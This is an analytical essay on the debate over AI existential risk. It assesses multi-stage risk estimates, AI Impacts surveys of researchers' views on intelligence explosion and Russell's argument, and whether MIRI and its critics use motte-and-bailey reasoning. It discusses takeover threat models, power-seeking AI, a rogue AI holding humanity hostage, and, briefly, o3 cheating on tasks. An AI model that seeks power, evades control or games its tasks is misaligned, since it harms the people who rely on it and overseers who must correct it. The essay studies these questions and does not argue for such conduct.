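Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, because each probability was conditional on the earlier stages having gone badly. The blogger added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply when an argument needs many things to be true. This defence of the method is correct, because the chance that several things all happen is the product of their conditional probabilities. A critic therefore has to say which number is wrong.

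Dividing a question into stages can also exaggerate danger. Harms gives the example of someone who thinks humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of the coming century, and concludes there is a 63% chance that it kills everyone. That person forgets that if people have survived until 2092, they will probably survive 2093 too. Cappelen and colleagues' argument about thousands of years of oversight is open to the same objection, unless new dangers keep appearing.

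Harms's charge is most convincing against the two alignment stages. If ordinary training fails, that is evidence that alignment is hard and that better methods will fail too. In the extreme case, the difficulty of alignment decides both stages, so the second stage makes no difference and the total rises from 2.6% to 8.6%. Bentham's Bulldog claims to have allowed for this, but gave both kinds of method the same 70% chance of success, so it is hard to tell by how much.

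Harms also lists risks that the five stages leave out. People might use an obedient AI to commit mass murder, one rogue AI might hold humanity hostage even if most others are aligned, or people might lose power gradually. The blogger's 2.6% estimate covered only misalignment, and the blogger had separately put the risk from misuse at 8%.

Harms credits Bentham's Bulldog with seeing that the book's core argument doesn't depend on takeoff speed. But the blogger's own risk estimate does, because it includes a chance that people shut AI down after a near miss. If AI went from harmless to unstoppable in a single jump, there would be no near miss, and the estimate without that stage would be 6.5%.

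The two men are also partly answering different questions. Harms points out that the book's title is about what happens *if* somebody builds a superintelligence with present methods. That claim doesn't depend on whether anyone builds one, whether better methods turn up, or whether people stop in time. Only two of the five stages are left, and 0.3 × 0.8 is 24%. Bentham's Bulldog could therefore consistently say both that misaligned AI has about a one in forty chance of destroying or disempowering us and that a superintelligence built with present methods has about a one in four chance of doing so.

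## Which version do researchers accept?

Proponents of a shorter argument often say that it convinces researchers who never accepted the classic one, and that people who work on AI risk don't rely on a fast takeoff or a single AI. Surveys give some evidence, mostly indirect, on both claims.

The main source for the first claim is AI Impacts, which has asked machine-learning researchers about an intelligence explosion and, in a separate question, about Russell's argument.

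### What the researchers read

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, from 2016. The researchers wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put nearly the same questions to about 4,271 researchers, and 738 (17%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) described a much larger survey from October 2023. The researchers invited people who had published at six venues instead of two, offered most of them $50, and received 2,778 replies (15%).

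Each respondent saw only some of the questions. The question about an intelligence explosion received 232 answers in 2016, 386 in 2022 and 299 in 2023. Respondents said how likely they found it to be "broadly correct" that, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, the usual feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

For the other question, respondents read Russell's 2014 summary, including his points about omitted variables and instrumental convergence, and said whether the argument "points at an important problem".

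| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the explosion argument broadly correct? | Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |
| | Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| | About even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 21% |
| | Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
| | Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% |
| Does Russell's argument point at an important problem? | Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% |
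| | Very important | 34% | 37% |
| | Moderately important | 31% | 24% |
| | Not important | 19% | 14% |
| | Not a real problem | 11% | 4% |

In 2023 the median respondent again gave the intelligence explosion argument about an even chance of being correct. That year 41% of respondents called Russell's problem very important, and another 13% called it one of the most important problems in the field.

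### Does Russell's argument reach more people?

In 2022, 82% of surveyed researchers thought Russell's problem was at least moderately important, while only 33% thought the explosion argument was likely or quite likely to be correct. This gap may not mean that more of them accept Russell's argument, because one question was about importance and the other about likelihood. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 30% chance counts as finding the argument unlikely, but would probably still call the problem it raises important.

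A good many researchers probably doubt the explosion argument but still take Russell's problem seriously. In 2022, 46% gave the explosion argument a chance of 40% or less, and 82% took Russell's problem seriously. These figures add up to 128%, so at least 28% of respondents must hold both views if the people who answered each question were typical of the whole sample. The same calculation gives at least 20% for 2016. Counting only those who called Russell's problem at least very important lowers the 2022 minimum to 4%, though the real overlap could be far larger.

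This supports a weak form of the proponents' first claim. It isn't evidence that Russell's summary persuaded respondents, because the published results don't compare their opinions before and after they read it.

The explosion question is also a poor measure of support for the classic argument. It doesn't mention danger, so someone who expects AI to cure every disease by 2040 could agree with it. It also allows up to five years for the explosion, far longer than the minutes to days that Bostrom describes. Thorstad, who thinks an explosion very unlikely, calls the surveyed claim a "weakened form" of the explosion argument.

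Another question, closer to the idea of a fast takeoff, asked respondents to assume that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to estimate the chance that machines will be *vastly* better at all professions within two years. The median answer was 10% in all three surveys. This may overstate belief in a rapid leap in intelligence, since the questionnaire, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), counted machines that were "vastly cheaper" as vastly better. When the period was thirty years, the median was 50% in 2016 and 60% in the later surveys. Most researchers evidently expect very powerful AI to follow human-level AI eventually, but doubt that it will do so quickly.

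Still, in all three surveys, the median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. Suppose one researcher held both median views, a 10% chance of a fast takeoff and a 5% chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe could come only through a fast takeoff, this person would have to think that half of all fast takeoffs end in catastrophe. If they think only a quarter do, fast takeoff accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the risk, and the other 2.5 must come from slower routes.

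This is only an illustration, because respondents may not hold both median views. But AI Impacts has published the anonymised 2022 answers, and at least 207 people must have answered both the question about long-run outcomes and the one about the explosion argument (559 + 386 − 738). An analyst could therefore check whether those who doubt an explosion are also the ones who see little risk.

### What changed between the surveys

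The share of respondents who rated Russell's problem at least very important rose from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022, and was 54% in 2023. The share who gave the explosion argument at least an even chance of being right went from 50% in 2016 to 54% in 2022, a difference that sampling error could easily explain.

Changes in wording probably don't explain the rise, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all the questions as identical across the three surveys. (The published 2016 table does call the second-highest answer "an important problem", without "very". If respondents saw that milder label, the true increase was probably larger.)

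A growing belief in an intelligence explosion doesn't explain it either, which fits the view that the two arguments appeal to people for different reasons. But Russell's formulation may have contributed little, because researchers were becoming more receptive to AI safety in general. The share who wanted society to prioritize safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

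AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The median estimate was a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%. Researchers seem to have become more worried, but we can't tell from an overall probability which argument worried them.

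Opinions about how fast AI should advance also don't show which version researchers accept, since someone could want to slow or stop AI development because of Bostrom's argument, Russell's, or worries about jobs. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

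### Important, but how dangerous?

AI Impacts overstated the 2016 results when its summary claimed "broad support" among researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. A researcher could consider Russell's problem important because it makes recommendation systems worse, and nobody asked whether it could lead to extinction. Researchers rated the problem as much more important in 2022 than in 2016, but their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

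Researchers also didn't treat the problem as urgent. In 2016, 63% thought working on it was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. By 2022 that share had fallen to 40%, still more than the 27% who thought it more valuable. Some of those who thought it less valuable may have believed that the problem was serious but that it was too early to make progress on it.

The answers about difficulty give proponents more support. In 2016, 33% of respondents thought the problem was harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and 57% thought so in both 2022 and 2023. Russell's argument depends on the problem being hard, because otherwise people would solve it. However, a problem could be harder than others in AI and still be solved before the machines become dangerous.

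Answers to a further set of questions from 2023 suggest that researchers accept one half of Russell's argument more readily than the other. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of them in 2043. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which is close to Russell's point about King Midas. The median respondent gave less than an even chance to only one trait, "take actions to attain power", which corresponds to the half of the argument that explains how a faulty objective leads to a loss of human control.

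Respondents to the same survey collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, so many may have pictured the systems of 2043 as weaker than those Russell worries about. Their doubts about power-seeking might not extend to more capable machines.

### Which catastrophe do people have in mind?

The second claim is about people who already work on AI risk, so surveys of the whole field can't test it. In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey they had sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. These included a takeover by a single superintelligence, Christiano's two failures, war, and misuse. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenarios were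 most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates.

These answers help show how much a researcher's case depends on a disputed premise. If a researcher thinks that, given an AI catastrophe, there is a 20% chance that a single superintelligence was responsible, then ruling out that scenario would lower their estimate of the total risk by at most a fifth. Opinion was so divided that the field as a whole neither relied on the classic scenario nor had abandoned it. Critics of the scenario were attacking something that some proponents still took seriously.

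The survey doesn't show what first convinced these people. Someone might have entered the field because of *Superintelligence* and later found other reasons to stay. People who lost faith in the classic argument and found no replacement may have left the field, so the survey would have missed them.

Researchers outside the field often worry about different harms, ones that people can cause with AI that does exactly as they ask. Asked in 2023 about the next thirty years, most respondents had substantial or extreme concern about the spread of false information (86%), manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian control (73%) and worsening inequality (71%). These concerns are closer to Kasirzadeh's account than to Bostrom's or Russell's, although respondents didn't necessarily expect any of these harms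 to end civilisation.

Similar views appear in written comments from Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). One respondent thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another objected to the focus on rogue AI and pointed to "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". A third wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", almost exactly what Etzioni had said a decade earlier. A few comments can't show how common these opinions are. But Etzioni's objection is about goals, so learning that the argument doesn't need a fast takeoff won't persuade someone who holds it.

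### How far to trust the answers

People who care about AI risk may be more willing to answer a survey about it. Bostrom and Vincent Müller recognised this when they surveyed leading AI researchers for *Superintelligence*. In their invitation, reprinted in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), they wrote that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody replied, and they urged people to answer even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided".

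AI Impacts tried to limit the problem by keeping its invitations vague. In 2016 the organisers also compared people who replied with people who didn't. Those who replied had spent less time in the field (8.6 years on average against 11.1) and had fewer citations (about 2,700 against 4,500). Grace and colleagues considered these differences small, but the comparison doesn't show whether the two groups held different opinions about risk. Portfolio adds that the latest survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the organisers sampled.

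The organisers weren't neutral, either. Dafoe argued with Etzioni in print in 2016 and co-authored the survey conducted that year. That is no reason to think they distorted the results, and the questions are public, but a sceptic might have chosen different questions.

A more serious problem is that researchers' answers aren't always consistent. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but their forecast for machines being able to take over every *occupation* didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close together. If a change of wording can move a forecast by almost seventy years, a difference of a few percentage points in agreement with one argument or another can't mean very much.

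Wording also affected estimates of catastrophe. In both 2022 and 2023, the median chance that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%. Other respondents estimated the chance that human *inability to control* AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since losing control is only one way AI could cause the disaster. After the 2022 survey, AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be noise, or that people were judging the more specific story by how well it matched their picture of the danger. The same gap appeared in the much larger 2023 sample, so noise is a less likely explanation. If the gap isn't noise, adding an assumption made catastrophe seem more probable. Early critics suspected this error, which is also a reason not to judge any version of the argument by how many people find it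 convincing.

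## Did proponents move the target?

Many proponents stopped relying on a fast takeoff or a single AI after critics attacked those premises. They may simply have learned something. Some critics suspect instead that proponents defend a modest claim when challenged and return to a bolder one afterward.

### What counts as a motte and bailey

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this manoeuvre after the motte-and-bailey castle, in which a stone tower on a mound (the motte) stands beside pleasant land surrounded by a ditch (the bailey). People want to live in the bailey but can't hold it against a serious attack, so they retreat to the dank tower until the attackers give up, then return. Shackel compared the bailey to claims that people want to make but can hardly defend, and the motte to claims that are easy to defend but hold little appeal.

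He was criticising postmodernists. Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), by a blogger who helped to popularise the term, uses the example "reality is socially constructed". This can simply mean that people see the world through their society's categories, so that one person calls a shade blue and another green. Hardly anyone disputes that. It can also suggest that nothing exists beyond the categories, which is much harder to defend. In the AI debate, the motte would be that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and the bailey that it almost certainly will.

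Futility Closet's *The Motte-and-Bailey Fallacy* (2023) points out that someone who retreats like this can even accuse critics of misrepresenting them. Proponents who complained that critics had attacked a premise the argument didn't need would sound the same whether or not they were being honest.

Two innocent things look similar. A person who revises a view also goes from a bold claim to a weaker one, but stays there. And a group whose members disagree will put forward both claims at once, although no single member believes both. Four questions help to tell these cases apart:

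- Did the same person make both claims?
- Did they make them in the same period?
- Did they make the bold claim again after retreating from it?
- Do they demand policies that only the bold claim would justify?

A "yes" to the third question is the most damaging. However, people can also return to a claim because of new evidence, as some did with recursive self-improvement after AI companies began using AI in their own research.

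In a 2014 post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Shackel explained that "motte and bailey" was his name for a kind of doctrine, which is a body of claims, and not for a fallacy, which is a single bad argument. If one person defends the motte and another asserts the bailey, neither has committed a fallacy. But if both say they hold the same doctrine, critics can fairly object that one is protecting the other's claim from criticism.

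### Goertzel's complaint about *Superintelligence*

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who calls himself a "tremendous AGI optimist" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), reviewed Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). He agreed with much of it. He thought human-level AI might be only one or two decades away and would probably become far superhuman within years. But he objected that Bostrom had shown that catastrophe was possible and then wrote as if he had shown it was likely.

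The orthogonality thesis, for instance, is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle. Goertzel replied that mere possibility is no reason to worry, since thermodynamics also allows your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken. Bostrom also says that a "wide range" of goals would lead a "broad spectrum" of agents to seek things like resources. Goertzel asked whether that meant 90% of agents or 0.01%. He also argued that the AIs people build and teach won't be a random sample of possible minds, which anticipated Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows.

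Goertzel found no sentence in which Bostrom says that ordinary research would probably produce an AI that kills everyone, but he thought the book suggested it throughout. Bostrom asks in the title of Chapter 8 whether doom is the default outcome, although Goertzel read the chapter as arguing only that doom is plausible. The book has no matching chapter on whether utopia is the default. When Bostrom describes a fast takeoff, he writes that nobody notices anything unusual "before the game is already lost", which assumes that the AI is hostile.

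Much of this comes from the word "default". Suppose, with invented numbers, that catastrophe is 90% likely if nobody solves the control problem, that there is a 20% chance nobody does, and that a solution removes the danger. The overall risk is then 18%, so doom is the default but still unlikely. Goertzel himself summarizes Bostrom as thinking that terrible outcomes are "very likely" unless particular conditions are met. So the book does make the bold claim, but with a condition that readers can easily forget, especially given the chapter title.

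Bostrom is guilty of slanted emphasis, which is a lesser fault than a motte and bailey. He wrote the whole book, so the first two questions are easy to answer, but Goertzel gives no example of him asserting that doom is likely overall, withdrawing the claim under pressure and then asserting it again. The policy question counts against Bostrom a little. According to Goertzel, he wanted heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps to allow only a small group of government-approved researchers to develop it. A small chance of catastrophe clearly justifies close attention, but it less clearly justifies such a severe restriction, especially if advanced AI could also protect people from other dangers, as Goertzel hoped.

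Goertzel's disagreement with staff at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was simpler. In 2010 he criticised them for arguing that indifferent, destructive AI was highly probable or almost certain. He considered Bostrom's case a more rigorous statement of the same idea, so Shackel's point about people who share a doctrine could apply. But Goertzel describes the staff as making the bold claim often and vehemently, and he doesn't describe them retreating from it, so they weren't being evasive, though they may have been wrong.

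### Did MIRI change its account of the hard part?

Bostrom gave examples of instructions going wrong, such as an AI that is told to make us smile and paralyses our facial muscles. Goertzel thought these examples applied only to machines programmed with an explicit goal, and that an AI might learn human values by interacting with people. Language models later learned from a huge amount of human writing, and they usually do what their users mean. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should have changed MIRI's mind more than it had.

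Barnett's charge is about whether an AI can reliably *tell* us which outcomes are good, not whether it would *understand* what people value or *care* about bringing good outcomes about. He agrees that MIRI never doubted that a powerful AI would understand, and that it always expected trouble in making one care. But MIRI also wrote a good deal about "value identification", the problem of specifying a function that gives the value of any outcome and that people could then build into a machine as its goal. According to Barnett, MIRI considered both value identification and making an AI care to be hard. GPT-4, then the leading language model, could already judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, so he thought MIRI should admit that half of the problem had turned out easier than it expected.

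Both sides appealed to what MIRI had written years before.

| Old text | What supports Barnett | What supports MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) | A wish to get your mother out of a burning building goes wrong because it omits most of what you want | The lesson can be that an AI's goals must contain a great deal of information |
| Bensinger's essay on a genie that "knows but doesn't care" | The genie faithfully pursues a badly written goal | Learning what people meant doesn't change the genie's goal |
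| Yudkowsky's talk (2016) | He explains why alignment is hard with a fable about programmers who specify the wrong goal | The goal does its damage because the AI optimises it so powerfully |
| Soares's paper on learning values (2016) | He says extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task" | He is asking how to extract them *safely* |
| Soares's talk (2017) | Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room, and the "first difficulty" is what Mickey's instructions left out | He also lists the problem of connecting the machine to its goal correctly |
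| MIRI's research agenda (2017) | It calls writing out people's full intentions implausible even for simple tasks | It says an AI must also be built to pursue the intended goals, and might learn them from examples |

Barnett is right that these texts treat specification as a serious difficulty. His best evidence is the genie in Bensinger's essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care." In 2023 people quoted that phrase to mean that an AI could know our values without adopting them. In the essay, though, the genie cares a great deal about the goal it was given and ignores only what its makers meant by it. A better-written goal would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help with an AI that doesn't adopt the goals people give it.

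Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because all of it had to get into the AI's *preferences*, which he had always considered much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared GPT-4's good predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real part of the machine but shouldn't make anyone more hopeful about building it. Barnett answered that he had never said MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and that he suspected Yudkowsky was replying to a stock character rather than to him.

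Bensinger did address the distinction, saying that MIRI had never thought that a tool that tells us what is good was an important part of the problem. This is hard to reconcile with Soares's 2017 talk, in which he said that "the critical work is mostly in designing an effective value learning process" and connecting the machine to the result.

Soares gave a better defence in the same discussion. He said the hard part of specifying values was finding concepts that stay good when a powerful machine optimises for them. It had never been knowing whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model judges 99.9% of plans correctly. A person who asks it ten questions will probably never see a mistake. But if a machine uses the model to choose the best of a million plans, about 1,000 of the judgments will be wrong, and if one of those errors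 gives a terrible plan the highest score, the machine will choose that plan.

Barnett's definition allows this reply. He describes value identification as finding a function that a machine can *optimise* safely, but he counts GPT-4 as close to a solution because its judgment is "about as good as humans". He could answer that Yudkowsky has elsewhere asked only for an AI that doesn't kill everyone. But even a function that meets this lower standard must remain safe when a machine searches for whatever scores highest on it.

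MIRI's expectations also help explain the early texts. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. On that view, an AI that understood instructions would arrive only shortly before one that could take over, too late to help much. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to be so good at language so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI. Yudkowsky likewise said that because nobody had foreseen GPT-4, they hadn't phrased their explanations to prevent misunderstandings that arose only after it.

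The same people did shift their emphasis, but the statements are years apart, and none of the three has since gone back to presenting specification as the main difficulty. Their call to stop AI development rests on the difficulty of making an AI care, and they defend that claim openly. They therefore revised their position rather than using a motte and bailey, though they were wrong to describe the revision as smaller than it was. A reader who reviewed the dispute later said that "we" had all changed our minds between about 2007 and 2023, and that people easily forget doing so. Barnett admitted after a year that careless wording had made his essay easy to misinterpret.

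It is a separate question whether the remaining difficulty is as serious as MIRI says, but o3's cheating suggests that real systems at least sometimes know what people want without caring about it.

### The strong claim and the useful claim

Yudkowsky and Soares did not hide their boldest claim, since they made it the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger's defence of the book after MacAskill criticised it is a harder case.

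Bensinger at first thought MacAskill was fairly relaxed about AI. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told him he had misread MacAskill, who considered the risk of a takeover enormously important. In that case, Bensinger said, MacAskill seemed to share most of the views MIRI cared about, for example that AI companies were behaving irresponsibly, that governments should monitor computing power, and that the world might need to slow or halt AI development. These views mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or much higher.

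Shlegeris agreed that the weaker claims mattered most for decisions. But Yudkowsky and Soares had centred their book on a stronger claim, that superintelligence built on current trends would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. Shlegeris and MacAskill both thought the book failed to justify this claim, and Shlegeris considered it reasonable for a reviewer to respond to what the authors had emphasised. Bensinger accepted that such criticism was "100% reasonable", but he still wanted reviewers to say more about where they agreed, especially when writing for a hundred thousand people on Twitter.

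Bensinger had argued that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that everything will go well, so a race to superintelligence has a double-digit chance of ending in ruin. MacAskill objected that neither the book nor his review was about a 10% chance of ruin. He granted that it was logically possible to believe both that the risk is 10% and that only a worldwide moratorium would reduce it, but said he didn't know anyone who did. He himself thought that the risk was high but not extremely high, and that people should try "everything and the kitchen sink".

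An example with invented numbers can show whether the case for a halt depends on the strong claim. Suppose a package of smaller measures would halve the risk. Suppose also that a worldwide halt would remove the risk but have a 4% chance of causing an equally bad outcome, for instance by letting careless developers catch up before research resumes.

| Risk if nobody acts | Smaller measures halve it | Smaller measures cut it by a tenth | Worldwide halt |
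|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 81% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 4% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 4% |

If catastrophe is nearly certain, a halt is by far the best choice either way. At 10%, it is still the best choice, though only narrowly if the smaller measures halve the risk. At 5%, it is the best choice only if the smaller measures hardly work. Bensinger is therefore right that a modest risk can justify a halt. But the smaller the risk, the more the answer depends on how much the smaller measures would achieve and how dangerous a halt would be. MacAskill is more hopeful about the smaller measures than Bensinger is, and more worried about a halt.

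The book itself keeps its strong and weak demands fairly separate, and it argues honestly for the weaker policy from a weaker claim. According to forecaster Peter Wildeford's summary, which Harms reproduces in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate global halt because they consider extinction nearly certain. They ask readers who aren't fully convinced to at least help build the ability to pause later.

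Yudkowsky and Soares therefore pass the test, since they make the bold claim openly and haven't retreated from it. Bensinger's defence comes closer to a motte and bailey than anything in the other two cases. He belongs to the same organisation and was defending the same book at the same time, so Shackel's point about a shared doctrine applies. If MIRI tells the public to support a halt because everyone will die, and tells philosophers to support it because even a 10% chance of that is too much, the second argument protects the first from criticism. But Bensinger said he was moving to the weaker claims and urged everyone to emphasise them, which people don't do when they plan to return to the stronger ones.

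Which claim proponents make also has practical effects. MacAskill described trying to persuade somebody who could have doubled all philanthropic funding for AI safety. The conversation failed because this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they considered dumb.

Two narrower complaints, both quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, fit Shackel's account more closely. Christiano says Yudkowsky often "equivocates" between saying that alignment has to work on the first critical try and saying that people can't learn anything from experiments before it. Shackel calls a sentence with one trivial reading and one exciting reading a "Troll's Truism", and "we only get one try" can work like that. Shlegeris kept asking what would happen if AI improved gradually, and found that people switched between defending a claim about that hypothetical and saying what they actually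 expected to happen. A person who switches like this can support a claim about gradual progress with reasons that assume a jump.

Both complaints identify a real ambiguity, but neither shows that proponents deliberately retreated to a weaker claim. Shlegeris was talking about several people in one discussion, who may have disagreed with each other. MIRI's staff have since said plainly that they consider earlier work relevant but insufficient. Anyone at MIRI who now argued that such work teaches us nothing would be returning to the stronger claim, which is harder to defend.

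### Critics who change their objections

Proponents can also fairly complain that critics often refute a stronger claim than the one at issue. In an early example, Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran MIRI, replied to the computer scientist Drew McDermott. McDermott had discussed whether a machine could quickly solve all NP-complete problems, a notoriously difficult class in mathematics. Muehlhauser agreed with him about the mathematics, but said an intelligence explosion requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people. Delivery software can beat every human planner without finding the perfect route each time. Muehlhauser wrote this two years before *Superintelligence* was published, so he wasn't retreating from anything Bostrom said in it.

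Some sceptics also use a motte and bailey. One forum commenter complained that people conflate "humanity will probably survive superintelligent AI" with "this isn't worth worrying about". The first claim is easy to defend, and most people who worry about AI would agree with it. But it doesn't imply the second, which would justify doing nothing, because a 5% chance of extinction is worth worrying about even though survival is very probable. A critic in the discussion of *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* avoided this mistake by saying that he was arguing against a 99% chance of doom, not for a 0% chance.

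Critics sometimes replace one objection with another when the first fails. Etzioni, for example, first said that intelligence isn't autonomy, then that superintelligence was too far off to matter, and he didn't defend the second objection after Dafoe and Russell answered it. It is fine to have two objections, and both could be sound. He would deserve the charge of moving the target if he had kept making the second objection to other audiences after their reply.

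A useful check on either side is whether people change their risk estimates when one of their reasons fails. Suppose a critic puts the risk at 1% because takeoff will be slow, loses that argument, and still says 1% because AIs won't seek power. The first reason probably wasn't what kept the estimate low, though the second could happen to be exactly as strong. The same reasoning applies to a proponent who stops expecting a fast takeoff and still puts the risk at 90%.

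### Newer arguments from newer people

A group's arguments can change without anyone changing their mind, if new people join. A reader of Adamczewski's essay suggested that some people in 2010 must already have thought the main danger was bad people using AI, and may even have said so, but that the community only later expanded to include them. The same reader pointed out that an old worry, whether an AI's values would stay stable as it rewrote itself, never had anything to do with sudden growth. The old and new arguments therefore overlapped more than they would have if proponents had simply retreated from the old ones.

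A participant in another forum discussion thought this excused too much. They argued that if the old arguments had been sound, newcomers would have refined them instead of offering different ones, so the shift was evidence that the old arguments hadn't convinced people. Someone replied that when a researcher writes about a problem missing from *Superintelligence*, that gives us no reason to think the book was wrong. This is true of new problems, since researchers tend to write about what others haven't covered, but less true of premises that newcomers rejected. The first participant reported hearing from many researchers who doubted that one project would leap ahead of everyone else, which is some evidence against that premise, though not evidence of bad faith.

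A selection effect also makes proponents look evasive to outsiders, even if everyone involved is sincere. When people can analyse a danger clearly, they usually find out whether it is serious, and stop worrying if it isn't. If nobody knows how to analyse it, the worry remains. As each version of the AI risk case becomes clear enough for critics to refute, the remaining concern will tend to be about versions that are still vague.

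Proponents can make it easier to tell the difference. In 2021, when the researcher Rohin Shah sent Yudkowsky a draft summary of his main argument, Yudkowsky asked people to stop calling anything his "main argument" unless he had called it that himself. The request was reasonable, but it leaves critics to guess which objections would matter to him. Adamczewski wanted researchers to say which arguments their own concern depends on. If they also recorded their estimated probability of catastrophe, a critic who refuted one of those arguments could see whether the estimate fell.
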